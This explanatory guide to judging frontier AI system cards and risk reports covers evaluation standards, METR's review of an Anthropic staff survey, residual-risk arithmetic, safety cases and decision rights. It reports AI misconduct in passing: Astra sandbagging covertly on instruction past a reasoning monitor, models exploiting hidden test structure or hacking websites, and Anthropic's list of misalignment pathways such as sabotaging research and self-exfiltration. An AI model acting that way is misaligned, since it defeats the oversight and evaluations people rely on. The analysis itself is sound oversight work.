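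STREAM starts with threat relevance. The developer has to name the ability the test measures, the kind of attacker who might want it and the kind of misuse. A test of laboratory troubleshooting, for instance, matters most if the company worries about novices who can find instructions but can't make them work. The developer must also state which scores would count for or against the ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. It should also print an example question and answer, with the dangerous parts blacked out. None of the three reports included such an example. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning.

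The next group of criteria covers how the developer built and graded the test. The answer format alone can change the result. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which designed the test, prefers a harder version in which the model must pick every correct statement. o3 scored 44 percent on that version and o1 scored 35. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress between the two models, possibly because the easier version had reached its ceiling.

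The developer should report who graded the written answers, how they did it, and how well the graders agreed. If another AI model did the grading, the developer should name it and state whether anyone checked its marks against those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously.

The next thing to check is elicitation, meaning how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform well. A half-hearted attempt produces a low score, which can look like evidence of safety. STREAM therefore requires the developer to describe the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing limits, as well as the safeguards in force and any attempt to get round them. Reed and colleagues found no report that gave all these details in full. They suggest that developers may worry about helping attackers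 or revealing something valuable to competitors, and recommend that developers show the details to an independent party that can vouch for them.

A developer should report its scores with a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under other conditions, such as with different tools. The average score often isn't enough, because a model that usually gives harmless answers but occasionally produces a very dangerous one may have an unremarkable average. McCaslin and colleagues therefore expect the maximum to be informative as well.

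A score also needs a baseline, and human experts usually provide the best one. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed improvement but not how good the model was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini came out ahead on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the other three, although on one test the humans had faced a harder format. The comparison depends on who the experts were, how much time and help they had, and whether they were trying. Tired or badly paid experts make a model look more dangerous than it is. Comparing models only with other models can make them look less dangerous than they are, because each new model can seem only slightly more capable than the last even as the small improvements add up to a dangerous one.

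The last group covers interpretation. The developer should connect its conclusion to particular results, describe important disagreements, predict how the model might improve over the next few months and state how long its staff had to think before the release. It should also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. In an invented example from the standard, a company lists five possible results and commits to a higher risk rating if three of them occur. None of the three reports contained anything this specific.

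### Marking one of Astra's biology tests

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology partly because of a test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each. Each question describes a mistake and the failed result, and the model has to find and fix the error. OpenAI gave the test to 12 experts and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 percent, as its threshold. Astra scored 48.44 percent, or 63.46 percent if its refusals count as successes.

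The marks in the table cover only the prose of the card's biology section. "Half" means that the prose meets most of STREAM's minimum requirements, which is slightly more generous than the standard's own rule. Some of the missing details could appear in a chart or elsewhere in the card, and they would count under STREAM.

| STREAM criterion | What OpenAI reports | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ability and threat | Hands-on troubleshooting, as a bottleneck for novices trying to create known severe threats | Full |
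| Meaning of scores | A threshold of 36.4%, with no word on when OpenAI chose it | Half |
| Example question | A type of error, but no question or answer | None |
| Number of questions | 156, from 52 procedures | Full |
| Format and scoring | Short answers, with no scoring rule | Half |
| Source of the answer key | PhD scientists wrote the questions and other experts reviewed them | Half |
| Grader, process and reliability (three criteria) | Nothing | None |
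| Model version | Only the name "Astra" | None |
| Safeguards during the test | Refusal training, but nothing about filters or attempts to get round refusals | Half |
| Elicitation | "A variety" of methods, including prompting | None |
| Score | 48.44%, or 63.46% adjusted for refusals | Half |
| Uncertainty and other conditions (two criteria) | Nothing in the prose | None |
| Human sample | 12 independent PhD experts | Half |
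| Human score | The 80th percentile only | Half |
| Conditions for the humans | Nothing | None |
| Conclusion | High, because three of four tests exceeded their thresholds | Full |
| What would change it | Laboratory studies might | Half |
| Forecast and time for review (two criteria) | Nothing | None |
| Doubts and disagreements | The test may have become too easy | Half |

An outsider can still estimate some of the uncertainty in this comparison. Treating the 156 questions as independent gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 41 to 56 percent for Astra's unadjusted score, which excludes the threshold. The true interval is probably wider, because the questions come in groups of three, each about a single procedure. The threshold is less certain because it is the 80th percentile of only 12 experts' scores. It depends on the best two or three, and a different dozen experts might have moved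 it several points.

The gap between the two scores suggests that Astra refused about 15 percent of the questions. A score of 48.44 percent on 156 questions works out to 75.6 questions, so it can't be a plain count of right answers from one complete run. OpenAI must have averaged several runs, given partial credit or left some questions out, but it doesn't specify which in the text. Without the questions, the scoring rule and the identity of the grader, nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test or judge whether the marking was strict.

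Astra scored 63.33 percent on another of the four tests, a 60-question set on practical know-how. This was below the threshold of 80, but counting refusals as successes raised the score to 90. OpenAI explains the adjustment and gives both figures, so readers who disagree with the method can see how much difference it makes.

Readers can check OpenAI's virology test result against that of a second tester, SecureBio. OpenAI reports a score of 55.78 percent, or 63.11 percent if refusals count as successes. SecureBio excludes refused questions and got 57.8 percent on the pre-release version it tested. Excluding refusals from OpenAI's figures gives about 60 percent, so the two results roughly agree. Both sets of results appear in OpenAI's card, but for the previous model, readers can also compare OpenAI's account with SecureBio's own *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In that report, SecureBio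 found that the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90 percent.

The more consequential claim is that Astra does not need to be treated as Critical in biology. A Critical model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or do the whole job without people. OpenAI bases this claim on four tests of predictions about proteins and viruses. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, and its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The tests could have contradicted the claim, but OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, admits that three were difficult to set, and does not explain how many Astra would have had to cross to count as Critical.

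Low scores also indicate low capability only if the model tried to do well. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid getting caught, a monitor that read its reasoning detected less than 11 percent of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly 100 percent for the previous model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so this result is not evidence that it held back on the biology tests. But a low score from Astra is weaker evidence than the same score from its predecessor.

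Outside readers can't detect some faults, however carefully they check the numbers. OpenAI retired an older protein test partly because early versions of the model had inferred that each set of candidates contained exactly one right answer, which the testers meant to hide. The name of a setting in the test software included "single_true". OpenAI found the problem by reading transcripts, and outsiders know about it only because the company reported it in the card.

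### Who ran the test and on what terms

STREAM covers the test in detail but has less on the people who ran it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a record of that context, which a developer could publish separately or include in its system card. It has six parts:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the results will be out of date
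- how they did it
- what access, time and money they had
- how the developer chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

In every part, the auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings. Staufer and colleagues drew up this list from 25 earlier papers and refined it in interviews with ten experts.

They then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each component 0 for no information, 1 for a minimum and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the auditors had evaluated (1.25), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and selection and payment (0.15). Twelve of the 20 reports described the auditors' expertise, but only three gave the auditors' background. As with STREAM, the scores measure openness, so disclosing that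 there was no review and explaining why would earn full marks for that part.

The Astra card, for example, includes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute also reported that it had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. Without that note, a reader might take the missing agent results as reassuring.

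### When the evidence is a staff survey

Some safety claims rest more on opinion than on benchmarks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, automating research in any field. Its argument started with AI research, which it treated as an early sign of what models could do in other fields. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level AI researcher, it was not close to automating AI research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

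The fullest outside account of that survey is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which METR published in May along with an earlier version. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. Its agreement depended on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original report.

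The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could be doing an entry-level researcher's job within three months. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But five of the 16 had not chosen "unlikely" at first. Anthropic went back to those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

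METR called this a significant issue. It suggested that it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up. It also noted that Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, and that employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and found no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

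The survey's wording was slanted in the same direction. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the safeguard level above ASL-3, and staff read at the start that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do.

METR rated the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor issues. It was more concerned about the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1 percent and one who put it at 45 percent would have ticked the same box. METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately, because its own trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of surveys about how AI affects people's work.

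The sample size is worth working through, because readers will meet small surveys elsewhere. Suppose that a share *p* of all the company's researchers would answer yes. If the company picks *n* of them at random, the chance that every one answers no is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The upper limit is 17.1 percent for 16 people and 18.1 percent for the 15 who actually answered. So a unanimous no from a group this size is compatible with about one researcher in six disagreeing. Getting the limit below 1 percent would take 299 unanimous answers.

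Even that overstates what the survey supports. The formula assumes random selection and independent answers, and it uses the answers people gave after the follow-up. Five of the 16 did not choose "unlikely" at first, which gives an interval of roughly 11 to 59 percent. The limit also applies to the share of staff who would say yes, not to the probability that the model can do the job. If all 16 had privately put that probability at 40 percent, they would still all have answered no.

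METR had two further objections, which a larger survey would not have answered. It thought that AI research probably was an early sign of automation in other fields, but wanted Anthropic to support that claim with arguments and evidence. It also objected that AI could be dangerous well before it fully automated research. If models did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment while people only set the direction, progress might still accelerate enormously.

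METR recommended that future surveys include more participants, neutral wording, a description of how long each person had used the model, and an answer option such as "less than 1 percent". It also suggested tracking metrics that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power. The later version of its review drops the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

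### Drawing the argument

METR objects to different parts of Anthropic's argument, and a diagram can make those parts easier to see. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) propose drawing such a diagram for each claim in a system card. They use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, in which a claim rests on grounds (the evidence) and a warrant (the reason the evidence supports the claim).

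In Anthropic's case, the survey answers are the grounds. The warrants are that employees can judge what the model will soon be able to do, that AI research is an early sign for other fields, and that only full automation is dangerous. The missing answer is a fault in the grounds, but most of METR's other significant objections concern the warrants, which are easier to overlook because companies often leave them unstated.

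Khuu and colleagues also connect each claim to the requirement it seems meant to satisfy. Two annotators reviewed the GPT-5 card and settled their differences with a third expert in about ten hours of meetings. They found 74 claims and inferred 22 requirements, since OpenAI had not stated any explicitly. Support was very uneven, with 29 claims related to the single requirement on biological and chemical capability and only one to the requirement that GPT-5 be fair. Another requirement, on users' emotional dependence, amounted to a plan for more research and included nothing a reader could measure.

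Several requirements were only relative, such as producing fewer false statements than earlier models. A model could meet that requirement and still produce many. The annotators also had to define some important terms themselves, including "safeguard", so another team might draw different diagrams from the same card. The work is also slow, and the cards are long (about 60 pages for GPT-5 and more than 200 for Claude Opus 4.6), so most readers would do better to diagram only the few claims the release depended on.

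### How often the evidence is there

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, checked claims on a larger scale. It covered 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Mahule used a three-point scale based on OECD policy to measure how well the documents supported each claim.

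| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims did worst, with slightly more unsubstantiated than well supported. The interval for the overall 38.1 percent is 33.5 to 42.8, so the shortfall is not due to chance in which claims Mahule sampled.

That interval doesn't correct for the choice of documents, though. Many developers on Hugging Face are small teams with no safety staff, and HELM's reports come from evaluators rather than the companies that built the models. The percentages may not hold for the long system cards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. The percentages also measure whether a reader could verify a claim, not whether it was true.

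## Working out what risk is said to remain after safeguards

A capability test shows what a model can do, but harm also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how often its safeguards stop them, and what the people who aren't stopped manage to do. Companies therefore distinguish the inherent risk a model would pose without safeguards from the residual risk that remains with safeguards in place. Capability tests are evidence about inherent risk, but the case for releasing a powerful model depends on residual risk.

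According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for example, Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Taken alone, that result is a reason to withhold the model. The case for releasing it has to rest on evidence that the safeguards work, which tests of Astra's hacking ability can't provide.

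A capability rating can also be more cautious than the evidence behind it. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as High capability in biology and chemistry. But it wrote in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating activated extra safeguards as a precaution, so a reader shouldn't treat it as a measurement of inherent risk.

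### What "low" can mean

In this invented example, people make 1,000 attempts a year to use a model in a serious attack. The safeguards stop 99 percent of them, and 1 percent of the rest succeed. The expected number of successes in a year is:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1

If the safeguards stop only 90 percent, the answer is ten times higher:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 1

The chance of at least one success in a given year is about 10 percent in the 99 percent case and about 63 percent in the 90 percent case. A company could honestly call either risk "low", because on average at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts fail.

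All three inputs are hard to determine. The company can't know the number of attempts before release, and if there are 10,000, even the better safeguards lead to one expected success. The 99 percent could refer to attempts or to people. The difference matters because someone who makes 100 independent attempts against safeguards that stop 99 percent of attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The final 1 percent has to describe the people who get past the safeguards. They are probably more skilled than the rest, so a trial with ordinary volunteers would understate their chances.

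The safeguards are the easiest of the three to test. If outside testers get dangerous answers in 3 of 500 attempts, the best estimate is that the safeguards stop 99.4 percent of such attempts, with a 95 percent interval from about 98.3 to 99.9. That interval doesn't account for attackers who use methods the testers didn't think of.

### How the three companies get from capability to residual risk

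OpenAI's procedure produces one report on the model's capabilities and another, the Safeguards Report, on the design of the protections and the evidence that they work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews both when it assesses the residual risk. OpenAI requires safeguards to leave the risk "sufficiently minimized", even for a Critical model it never plans to release. A reader of an OpenAI system card should therefore look for evidence on capabilities, evidence on safeguards, and an explanation of why the safeguards are sufficient for those capabilities.

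This procedure dates from April 2025 and is due to change. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

Google DeepMind describes more steps in version 3.1 of its framework:

1. Early-warning tests measure how close a model is to a critical capability level. An alert threshold is meant to warn the company before a model gets there.
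2. If the model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. They may add safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, they may change the alert threshold instead.
3. If the model reaches a critical level, or one of the lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm, staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the residual risk.
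4. For a model at a critical level, staff add a safety case to that assessment.
5. An internal governance body decides whether the residual risk is acceptable before the model's external release.
6. After release, incidents and other new information can lead the company to revise the assessment.

The assessment in step 3 may consider how well the safeguards work, how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, how widely Google DeepMind will release the model, and how often people have tried similar misuse. These are much the same inputs as in the invented example, but the company does not require anyone to put numbers on them.

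The acceptance rules also have exceptions. A model that reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level automatically counts as an acceptable risk. For misuse, Google DeepMind requires an acceptable residual risk only for external releases, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own staff. For risks from automated AI research and from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use. The company may accept weaker protection for model weights than it recommends if other developers protect similar models to the same level. It acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this continued reliance on internal judgement.

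For each threat, Anthropic promises to analyse the "remaining absolute risk", its term for residual risk, before giving an overall assessment. The policy's test is whether a developer can make "a strong argument", for example that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. The policy does not set a maximum level of remaining risk.

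The word "absolute" matters because residual risk can also be marginal, meaning the amount a release adds to the risk from everyone else's models. Suppose the attackers in the invented example could get the same help from a rival's model. A company whose safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts would still expect one successful attack a year through its own product, but it could estimate its marginal risk as near zero because those attackers would have succeeded anyway.

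Google DeepMind allows arguments about marginal risk as one factor in its assessment. Anthropic allows them too, but promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. If Anthropic concludes that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

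Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Each company could justify its own risk by pointing to the others. Readers should therefore check which kind of risk a rating describes before comparing it with anything.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The company should also write out why the main claim follows if the smaller ones are true, so that outsiders don't have to guess at that reasoning as they do when they diagram a system card.

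For the invented model, the main claim might be that public release will lead to fewer than one successful attack every five years on average. The argument is that someone must attempt an attack, get past the safeguards and then carry it out, so multiplying an upper limit on the rate of attempts by upper limits on the probability of each later step gives an upper limit on the rate of successful attacks.

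| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| People will make at most 1,000 attempts a year | Records of misuse of earlier models | Attempts the company failed to recognise |
| Safeguards will stop at least 99 percent of them | Outside testers' attempts to get past the safeguards | A new method that attackers share with one another |
| At most 1 percent of the rest will succeed | Supervised trials with skilled volunteers | Attackers with more time or expertise than the volunteers |

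Together these limits allow one success every ten years, which leaves a twofold margin. If the safeguards stop only 90 percent, the company should expect five successes in five years, and the main claim fails. A critic can therefore dispute a single row and work out whether the main claim still holds.

Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that safety cases for advanced AI typically use: that the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt it (alignment). Each kind needs different evidence. For instance, a low test score may support an inability argument, but it doesn't support a control argument.

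Few published documents meet this standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The guidelines apply to training, before any decision about release. According to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the guidelines, someone from another team must write a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must then respond. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing the affected training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

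### Anthropic's August 2026 argument on misalignment

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, counts four threats and finds that Anthropic raised its rating for two, neither above "low". These were the production of known chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had discovered a gap in its filters, and misalignment in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also rated automated research "low", but with less confidence than before because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

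The misalignment section is the closest of these to a safety case. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, sets out its structure. Anthropic considers two models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one called Model 2 that it uses only internally. It lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could raise the odds of a later catastrophe:

- deliberately doing poor work on safety research in general
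- sabotaging particular safety research
- hiding flaws in code to help future misaligned models
- corrupting the data used to train future models
- copying itself to outside computers and operating there
- running undetected inside Anthropic
- undermining research at other AI companies
- undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic then divides the total risk into three parts:

total risk = natural misalignment through these eight pathways + natural misalignment through other pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

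"Natural" means that nobody put the misalignment there on purpose. Anthropic gives most of its attention to the first part, which it divides again by kind of misalignment. For each kind:

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

"Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, while "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. The table lists each factor's rating and the numbered claim that supports it.

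| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

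The weak points are fairly easy to find in the table. Anthropic accepts that its models are misaligned in some known ways, so its case in that row depends on the harm staying small and the safeguards working. It is least confident that it could limit the damage from pervasive misalignment, so its case there depends almost entirely on Claim 3. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, rejects Claim 6. He argues that Anthropic has probably not mitigated any pervasive misalignment it hasn't noticed.

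Claim 1, which is not in the table, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Most of the other claims depend on this one. Anthropic bases this inability argument on tests in which the models were bad at reasoning without leaving a trace, keeping things out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions. If Claim 1 is true, Anthropic can treat the absence of warning signs as evidence of safety.

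A company's failure to find a fault is more reassuring if the company was likely to catch one. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts with a 5 percent suspicion that a model has a severe hidden fault, and the company looks for it and finds nothing. If the company would catch such a fault 90 percent of the time, the reader's suspicion should fall to about 0.5 percent. If the model hides the fault so well that the company would catch it only 10 percent of the time, the suspicion should fall only to about 4.5 percent.

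According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and lists among its concerns the possibility that it has misjudged covert capabilities. He himself objects that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and behave accordingly.

Four arguments support Claim 3, but they are less independent than they look. The first is that earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment, but this again holds only if Anthropic would have noticed it. The second is that the results were obvious when Anthropic deliberately trained a model to be misaligned. Anthropic has been less confident in that argument since the hack of the AI company Hugging Face, an incident involving OpenAI. The third is that a model is very unlikely to become misaligned in use without showing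 signs of it in training, and the fourth is that Anthropic has stress-tested its alignment assessments.

Part of Claim 5 depends on four steps all holding. A model that tried to cause harm would probably try many times, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, Anthropic would detect at least one, and Anthropic would then prevent the harm. Even if each step had a 90 percent chance of holding given the ones before it (another invented figure), all four would hold only about 66 percent of the time. Mowshowitz doubts the detection step because Anthropic had discovered only in a later review that its models had hacked real websites during tests.

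Anthropic states two limits on Claim 2. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, is inherently hard to detect, and Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute when it published the report.

Claims 7 and 8 cover the other two parts of the total. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried its best to think of others. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because few people would want to engineer it and evading detection would be hard. The definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, so the rating would not cover a disaster that a model caused through careless work.

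### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the company's models as of summer 2025. Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" in February 2026 and changed it to "low" in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the change as Anthropic raising its estimate of catastrophic harm.

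According to Mowshowitz, the numbered claims imply that the risk through the eight pathways is very low, but Anthropic rated it "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. The new rating therefore means that Anthropic trusts its central estimate less, which is a reason for concern even if that estimate has not risen.

Mowshowitz points out that the total risk could not have been "very low", because Claim 8 rates engineered misalignment as "low" and a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts. Readers can check this because Anthropic published the structure of its argument.

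Readers can't check how large the risk is. Anthropic expresses the factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied together. A reader might take "low" to mean one chance in 100 or one in 100,000. Much of the evidence also comes from inside the company. GovAI considers risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Readers can learn less about remaining risk from Google DeepMind's documents on Gemini 3 Pro. The model reached no critical capability level, so the company's case rests on the model's lack of capability, and the reader's main job is to check the capability tests. Under the current framework, the model would also have to stay below the tracked levels to pass without a residual-risk assessment. When a later report concludes that a model is below a critical level, a reader should check whether the alert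 threshold has changed since the previous report. The company may have good reason to change it, but a model that would have triggered a closer look under the old threshold might not under the new one.

### Should companies state how much risk they will accept?

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI argue that a framework should state a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, in terms of probability and severity. Without one, the company still sets a tolerance through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily scrutinise it. A stated tolerance also lets outsiders see if the company later lowers its standards. All twelve frameworks they examined scored below 25 percent on this point, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

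Their model is the practice of older high-risk industries, including aviation and nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

One objection is that such a figure for AI would be falsely precise. Showing from operating experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that reactors meet the nuclear benchmark would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. Engineers instead estimate the risk by combining the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. AI companies have no comparable records for a model that sabotages research or helps someone design a new pathogen, and human attackers change their methods in response to safeguards. Each new model may also behave differently from the last, so even a good record might not apply to the next one.

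A number can also be easy to manipulate. In the invented example, the company with the weaker safeguards could cut its estimate from one expected success to 0.1 by assuming 100 attempts a year instead of 1,000. If nobody knows the true number of attempts, nobody can prove the assumption wrong, and the result looks more scientific than a rating of "low".

Stelling and colleagues accept that other industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. But they argue that AI companies need to set limits in advance, because some AI harms could be irreversible or global and companies may not get the chance to learn that way.

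The false-precision objection is strong against estimates of risk but weaker against tolerances, because a tolerance is a decision about what to accept, and a company can make that decision before it knows how to measure the risk. But outsiders could not tell whether a company had exceeded a tolerance that nobody can measure. To address this, Stelling and colleagues propose pairing measurable indicators. If a model reaches a certain score on a dangerous capability, its safeguards must also reach a certain score, and the company should explain why that combination keeps the risk within its tolerance. If it can't meet the safeguard score, it should pause. Readers could check both scores, though the explanation could still be wrong.

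A company that won't commit to a single figure can still publish a range. In the invented example, suppose it expects 500 to 5,000 attempts a year, that 0.5 to 2 percent would get past the safeguards, and that 0.5 to 2 percent of those would succeed. The expected number of successes then runs from about 0.01 to 2 a year. This range is awkwardly wide, but it's more useful than "low". A reader who would not accept one success every two years can see that the evidence doesn't rule out that rate. The number of attempts is the least certain of the three inputs, so the company might learn more from studying attackers than from testing its filters again.

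Verbal ratings could have numerical ranges too. If Anthropic defined "low" as, say, an annual chance between one in 10,000 and one in 100, readers would know roughly what the change from "very low" meant, and could object if they thought one in 100 was too high.

The document should also list the assumptions that matter most and the findings that would change the rating. Anthropic has done the first for Claim 1 by acknowledging how much depends on it. Before it tests its next model, it could also publish the score on hidden reasoning at which it would abandon the claim.

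## Identifying who accepted the remaining risk

After a company has rated the remaining risk, someone has to decide whether to accept it. Published documents usually attribute that decision to "we", which could mean the chief executive, a committee or the team that ran the tests. A reader who wants to know who was responsible should start with the company's framework, because it assigns the roles before any particular model is ready.

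Suppose engineers at a company write the risk assessment and a safety committee recommends a two-week delay. The chief executive approves the release anyway, and the board hears about it a week later. All of them were involved, but only the chief executive accepted the risk. The committee would share responsibility if the release had required its agreement. The board may have the power to reverse the decision, but being notified of it doesn't necessarily mean the board agreed to it.

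The verbs in a framework help to separate these roles. People who "review", "inform" or "recommend" are advisers, while people who "approve" or "determine" are making the decision. A reader should then look in the system card or risk report for the name or office of whoever decided, the date and the reason. The date shows which test results existed at the time, and the reason shows whether the decision followed the advice. The invented company could record all of this in a few sentences:

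> On 4 May our chief executive approved version 2 for paying customers. Our safety committee had recommended a two-week delay to retest the biology filters, but the chief executive rejected this because outside testers had already tried the same attacks. We will withdraw the approval if anyone finds a method that gets past the filters more than 1 percent of the time.

People also accept risks before a model is released. Staff may use it for months before customers can, and training itself can be risky. OpenAI now believes that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The decisions to continue training, use a model internally and release it may each have a different owner.

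### Decision rights in six frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, can approve or reject the group's recommendations. The group therefore has no veto. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees Leadership's decisions. The group's independence is also limited. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appointed its members for one-year terms under the first version of the framework.

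The members of the board committee are easier to identify. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* (2024) names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair and lists three other members. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee can delay a release until its concerns are addressed. Outsiders therefore know who could have delayed a release, but not whether the committee discussed a delay.

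Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU and OpenAI OpCo LLC for compliance in California. A regulator can tell from this which company to pursue, but not which person accepted a risk.

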